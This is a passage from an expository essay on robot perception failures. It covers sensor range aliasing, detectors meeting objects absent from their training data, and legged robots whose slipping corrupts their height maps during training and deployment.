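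Unfamiliar objects are a more serious problem for the comparison, because a distance formula contains no categories. A ToF sensor measures a bicycle and a wall in the same way, but the Minkowski network almost completely failed to label bicycles in Paris. Changes in how often familiar objects occur do have a counterpart in the hall example. For a new kind of object, the nearest counterpart is a target beyond a sensor's combined range, because in both cases the right answer is not among the possible outputs. An engineer can calculate that a target at 16 m will read as 1 m, but not which label a detector will give an object absent from its training data. The weak correlation Taori and colleagues found also suggests that tests with artificial corruptions are a poor substitute for data from new places.

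The three sensor failures do not capture how a robot's own actions can change its inputs. When ANYmal stepped onto a slippery platform, its feet slid and it misjudged its movement. That error corrupted the height map, which the policy uses to choose the next step. In a loop like this, a small error can lead the robot into situations its training never covered, so accuracy on recorded images may not predict how well the robot will perform.

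Some sensors use their earlier measurements to choose what to measure next. A wrong early estimate can misdirect Po and colleagues' adaptive lidar, so it occasionally tries other depths. A robot can likewise check an estimate by moving to a new viewpoint or testing the ground with a foot.

Miki and colleagues addressed part of the problem by letting the student policy choose the steps during training, so the data included situations its mistakes had caused. But the simulator drew map errors at random, whether or not the feet were slipping. The training therefore included bad maps and slippery ground without reproducing how slipping causes map errors.
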